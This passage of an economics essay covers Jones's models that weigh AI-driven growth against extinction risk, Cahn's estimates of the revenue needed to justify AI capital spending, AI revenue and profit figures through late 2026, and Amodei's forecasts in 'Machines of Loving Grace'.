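If growth is 10% a year and the yearly extinction risk is 1%, then g/δ = 10. At first, a year of life is worth 6 times annual consumption. Another year of AI therefore brings a gain worth 10% of consumption and an expected loss worth 1% × 6 = 6%, so the planner starts the AI. As people get richer, they value their lives more and extra consumption less. The planner stops the AI when a year of life is worth 10 times annual consumption.

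How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility (a risk aversion of 1), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. The value of life reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times as high as today. By then the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds half as much utility as the one before. Consumption needs to rise by 57%, so the planner stops after 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

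If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is 5. This is already below 6, so the planner never starts the AI, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says that the 1% and 2% are made up. The example shows that small differences in assumptions, well within the range of expert disagreement, can determine whether the planner runs the AI for 40 years or never starts it.

### Infinite consumption and longer lives

With a risk aversion of 2, Jones's utility function is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Utility is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.75 if it quadruples. It can never exceed 7, so no amount of consumption could make a year of life more than a sixth better than it is now.

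Jones uses this in a second model, in which society either adopts AI permanently or never does, and faces the extinction risk once, at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The planner adds up everyone's future utility, discounting it at a rate r equal to 1% plus the death rate. With a risk aversion of 2 the sum is proportional to 7/r − 1/(r + g), so the results are easy to reproduce:

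| Case | Sum of future utility | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325 | |
| AI brings 10% growth | 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7 | 4.9% |
| AI brings infinite consumption at once | 7/0.02 = 350 | 7.1% |
| AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate | 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458 | 29% |

The highest acceptable risk makes the gamble on AI worth 325, the same as going without it. For 10% growth, that risk is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

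Halving the death rate makes so much difference because it adds years of life, which do not lose their value as extra consumption does. It would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, longer than the lifespans Amodei forecast in "Machines of Loving Grace". Part of the effect comes from a larger population, since Jones keeps the birth rate constant and counts the welfare of everyone alive. But the acceptable risk of extinction is even higher, at 50%, in his example with a fixed number of births, where lifespans double and the planner does not discount the future.

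People who care a great deal about future generations could accept far less extinction risk than others, or far more, depending on whether AI also reduces mortality. In the case of infinite consumption, a lower discount rate, which gives the future more weight, cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

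### What the rule leaves out

Jones acknowledges that the model treats a 10% chance of human extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, since nobody would be left to rebuild or have children. On that view, the acceptable risk is lower than Jones's figures suggest.

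The planner in Jones's first model also has few options. Consumption grows only while the AI is running, which makes AI look better than it would if the economy could grow without it. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* adds growth of 2% a year without AI. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth under AI and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, this shortens the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

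Houlden also let the planner wait while researchers make the AI safer. A six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk by 5% or 10% is worthwhile only in some cases, mainly when extra consumption keeps much of its value and the planner discounts the future little. In the other cases, the loss from delayed growth outweighs the benefit of added safety. Houlden then calculated the best length for a pause and at first found that it was zero in many cases. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had produced answers that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the error corrected, a pause is worthwhile in more cases. All of these results assume that risk falls during a pause, which would require someone to do the safety research.

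Society could also pay to reduce the risk. Jones based his value for a year of life on estimates that value a whole life at about $10 million. By that measure, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than two years of consumption. In a 2025 paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones compared AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so he argued that similar spending could be justified. The right amount depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

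## What investors and AI companies expected: Sequoia's $600 billion question and Amodei's essay

In 2024 technology companies were spending record sums on chips, data centers and other lasting equipment (capital expenditure, or capex), and investors wanted to know whether the companies would recover the money. Acemoglu, Korinek and Suh, and Jones did not address who pays for AI. David Cahn calculated how much revenue would be needed to recover the spending. Dario Amodei, whose company needed the computing power, described what AI could do for human welfare if everything went right.

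### How Cahn arrived at $600 billion

Cahn first did this calculation in September 2023, in *AI's $200B Question*. Nvidia, the leading maker of the chips (GPUs) that train and run AI models, was on course to sell $50 billion of them a year. Each dollar spent on GPUs requires roughly another dollar for the rest of the data center, so the total cost was $100 billion. The businesses that rent this computing power also need to make money. If they keep a margin of 50%, only half of their revenue pays for computing, so they need $200 billion in revenue.

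In June 2024 he repeated the calculation in *AI's $600B Question*, published by Sequoia. The answer had tripled to $600 billion, which implies that Nvidia's sales had reached about $150 billion a year.

| | September 2023 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's yearly sales | $50 billion | about $150 billion |
| × 2 for the rest of the data center | $100 billion | about $300 billion |
| × 2 for the customers' margin | $200 billion | $600 billion |
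| AI revenue Cahn assumed | about $71 billion | about $100 billion |
| Gap | over $125 billion | $500 billion |

Cahn's revenue assumptions were deliberately generous. He allowed $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, and $5 billion each for six more companies, including Oracle and Tesla. OpenAI, which had by far the most AI revenue in June 2024, was taking in $3.4 billion a year. Some readers disputed the first doubling, and Cahn replied that Nvidia had since published the same ratio. He left out profit for the cloud companies that own the data centers, so the $600 billion figure is, if anything, too low.

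The $600 billion is revenue to be earned over the GPUs' lifetime, not in 2024 alone. In the 2023 post, Cahn explained that each year's GPU purchases have to bring in the required amount over their lifetime. He then subtracted one year's revenue from that amount, which makes sense only if companies keep buying at the same pace. If GPUs last four years and earn the same amount each year, one year's purchases have to earn $150 billion a year. After four years of equal purchases, the four sets of GPUs together have to earn $600 billion a year. Early in a build-out the yearly requirement is much lower, so the $500 billion gap overstated how far behind the industry was.

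### Why Cahn expected investors to lose money

Critics of the 2023 post had compared GPUs to railroads, arguing that once the tracks exist, the trains and towns will follow. Cahn agreed that uses would come, but he doubted that GPU buyers would profit from them. The owner of the only track between San Francisco and Los Angeles can charge a high price. But computing power is closer to a commodity rented by the hour, and new suppliers kept entering the market. When fixed costs are high and running costs are low, competition tends to push prices down to running costs, as it has for airlines.

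GPUs also lose value faster than railroad tracks. Nvidia had announced a chip, the B100, with 2.5 times the performance of its predecessor at a 25% higher price, or twice the performance per dollar. A company that had just filled a data center with the older chip would have to halve its prices to compete. Cahn added that even the railroad booms ruined many investors.

David Cahn of Sequoia still expected AI to create a huge amount of economic value, much of it through startups that would benefit from cheap computing, and he wrote that a bust would harm "primarily" investors. His doubts were about returns and timing, so they are compatible with rapid growth. Acemoglu's small productivity estimate instead reflects doubt about how useful AI will be.

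### The argument over spending in the summer of 2024

Both kinds of doubt appeared in a report that Goldman Sachs published the same month, "Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?" It put planned AI capital spending at about $1 trillion over the coming years and said the spending had produced little so far. The two skeptics were Acemoglu and Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research. In the summary reproduced by the blog beSpacific, Covello argued that AI wasn't built to solve the complex problems that would justify its cost, and that the cost might not fall as much as people expected. The Lowdown Blog's *Goldman Sachs Says Gen AI Costs Too Much To Deliver Reliable Profits* (2024) quotes the report's complaint that after 18 months "not one truly transformative" application had appeared.

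Three of Covello's colleagues disagreed with him and thought AI would eventually earn a return: Joseph Briggs, coauthor of the bank's 7% forecast, and the analysts Kash Rangan and Eric Sheridan. Covello was also wrong about costs, at least in the sense that the price of a given level of performance has since fallen to a small fraction of what it was.

The technology companies replied that spending too little was the greater risk. Sundar Pichai, head of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors so in July 2024 and added that any surplus infrastructure would be useful for a long time. Cahn's point about depreciation is an objection to that second claim. In a later post that Buteau quotes, Cahn explained the spending differently, saying that each cloud company felt it had to build now or lose out to the others. If so, every company could be acting sensibly while the industry as a whole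 built too much.

### Spending and revenue by late 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft kept building. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year, nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). The totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

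Cahn raised his figure too. According to Fernholz's *Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?*, he now puts AI infrastructure spending at $1.5 trillion and the revenue needed to justify it at $3 trillion. The $1.5 trillion covers whole data centers, so Cahn doubles it only once, to allow for the customers' margin. Fernholz gives the $1.5 trillion as the figure for 2026 but also writes of adding up three years of building, which would make it a running total. For comparison, the four companies' 2026 spending alone would require about $1.46 trillion in revenue by Cahn's method.

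Revenue has grown much faster than almost anyone expected. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies had already reached $100 billion by July, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's scoring of old forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, cites an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market, about double Cahn's generous assumption in 2024.

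So the demand is real, which partly answers Cahn's original question of where the revenue would come from. How much more revenue is needed depends on how one reads the $3 trillion. Spread over five years of use, it comes to $600 billion a year, or three times the present market. You and Bye calculate that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Another year of such growth would nearly be enough if the rest of the market kept up, but each new data center raises the amount needed.

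Growth had slowed by autumn. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue still grew about 25% in three months, from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, a figure given in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

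OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures aren't strictly comparable. When a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that news outlets had put OpenAI's revenue at $70 billion in September because investors had received a figure adjusted to Anthropic's method.

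### Why profit is still an open question

Anthropic's accounts show that a company can have many customers and still struggle to earn a profit. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but it made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the price of computing power bought at short notice, and also to a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Excluding the donation charge and stock-based pay, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19%. Price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue between the two quarters.

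The net loss over nine months was much larger, at $104 billion, but it is a poor guide to the business. Most of it reflects a change in the value of convertible notes and similar liabilities, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026).

Anthropic has agreed to about $900 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. EconoTimes reports that it expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, an average of roughly $108 billion a year, which exceeds its current revenue. The contracts make sense if revenue keeps growing quickly, but they could ruin the company if growth stops.

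The glut that Cahn predicted had not arrived by autumn 2026. Anthropic was paying significantly more for short-term computing than under its long contracts, which suggests a shortage. Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Cahn had already revised his expectations at the end of 2025, when he predicted in *AI in 2026* that the year would bring data center delays and faster adoption by users. His warning about investors' losses could still prove right, since a shortage can turn into a surplus when delayed projects open. Fernholz reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the asset manager Apollo, points out that the four big spenders expect their free cash flow (the cash left after investment) to accelerate sharply in 2028. That year would be a fairer time to judge the returns.

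### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

Amodei was writing about human welfare rather than revenue, and his claims were far larger. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, avoids the term AGI and speaks of "powerful AI", which he thought could come "as early as 2026", though it might also take much longer. By his definition, such a system would

- be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and able to prove unsolved theorems or write difficult software from scratch;
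- do anything a person can do when working through a computer, and do it better than the most capable humans;
- complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks without supervision;
- operate laboratory equipment and robots, though it has no body of its own;
- run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, separately or in teams.

Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". To estimate what it could achieve, he asks how much a task would benefit from more intelligence, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, and what would hold it back. He borrows the idea from economics. For example, an air force with too few planes gains little from another pilot.

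Amodei lists five limits. Processes in the outside world take time, so an experiment on mice takes months however clever the experimenter is. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics. Task models express the same idea with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Unlike the more cautious economists, Amodei expects AI to get around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments.

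### From biology to economic growth

Amodei is most confident about biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His main evidence is that many of them could have come sooner. Biologists knew about the bacterial immune mechanism behind CRISPR in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.

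Amodei concludes that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biomedical progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very skeptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He thinks clinical trials need not prevent the faster progress he predicts, because they are slow largely when drugs barely work, as most new ones do. By contrast, the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

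The CRISPR argument supports the view that talent matters in biology, but it gives little basis for the figure of ten. Once someone has made a discovery, it is easy to see how others could have made it earlier, and a list of successes leaves out the promising ideas that failed after years of work.

Amodei bases his forecast of a lifespan of perhaps 150 years on the 20th-century trend, in which life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 and which another doubling would continue. He concedes that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, often in childhood, whereas the next would require slowing aging itself. The trend is therefore weak evidence. If the forecast is right, it matters a great deal for welfare, because in Jones's model longer lives justify far more risk than extra consumption does.

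Amodei is less sure about the economy. He describes growth of 20% a year in developing countries as a "dream scenario". Half would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, following the example of East Asian economies that grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century, and half from the spread of new technologies. He writes that this would raise sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's current level in 5 to 10 years. At 20% a year, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, and only the ten-year figure is close to China's level. Population growth would push the date back, because the 20% refers to total GDP.

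Amodei gives several reasons for doubt. Corruption and weak institutions can defeat good plans, economies are too complex to steer precisely, and governments probably won't and shouldn't hand their policies over to an AI. Automation could also close off the usual route out of poverty for countries that haven't industrialized. He insists that 20% is a goal and would not happen by default.

Amodei expects human workers to stay valuable for a while. If AI does 90% of a job, the worker becomes more productive at the remaining 10%, and that part grows. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that this no longer holds and the present economic system stops making sense. Wages in Korinek and Suh's example follow a similar path, rising until machines can do most tasks and then collapsing. Amodei mentions a universal basic income but thinks it would be only a small part of the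 solution.

### Replies to Amodei, and his stake in the forecast

Amodei takes most seriously the objection that data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that greater intelligence would add very little. He attributes it to Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias, though he doubts that either fully believes it. Acemoglu similarly thinks large scientific advances are unlikely to affect the economy within ten years. Amodei answers that he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make rapid progress, especially if they could run experiments as well as analyze data. This is plausible for research but less convincing for economic growth, where many of the obstacles are political, and he largely accepts that.

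Amodei doubted that an AI could plan an economy, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Erik Brynjolfsson objected that companies such as Walmart and Uber are beginning to gather enough of that knowledge to understand consumers better than any decentralized process could.

Amodei also has a financial interest in being believed. He wrote that he usually avoids discussing AI's benefits, partly because it can look like propaganda from someone selling the product. In November 2026 his company, Anthropic, filed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, worth about $60 billion. He and his six co-founders will control 50.1% of the shareholder vote, according to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Expectations of enormous benefits help sell shares and justify $900 billion of commitments. That is a reason to check his arguments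 closely, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic about the previous 18 months, and more accurate than superforecasters.

Amodei has since extended the growth forecast to rich countries. In an interview in early 2026, he reportedly put their potential growth at 10% to 15% a year. At those rates, an economy becomes 2.6 to 4 times as large in a decade. Growth this fast has not appeared in the statistics, and Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

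### What can be checked in 2026

AI already meets the part of Amodei's definition about unsolved theorems. Todd reports that by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, and in September it appears to have solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI scientists, the median forecast was that AI would first solve such a problem in about 2054.

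Progress toward long unsupervised tasks has been fast but less complete. Todd cites the research group METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. It had reached three hours by April 2026, and Todd expected about six by the end of the year. Amodei's definition requires AI to complete tasks that take days or weeks. It also requires AI to outperform the best humans at everything they do through a computer, and strength in mathematics doesn't show that it can.

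The forecasts about disease, lifespan and poverty can't be tested yet, because Amodei's period of 5 to 10 years begins only when powerful AI exists. If it arrived in December 2026, the biomedical progress would be due between the end of 2031 and the end of 2036. People who disagree about whether AI meets the definition of powerful AI will also disagree about when the forecast has failed. Amodei adds that even after ten years, scientists might have doubled the human lifespan without yet being able to tell.
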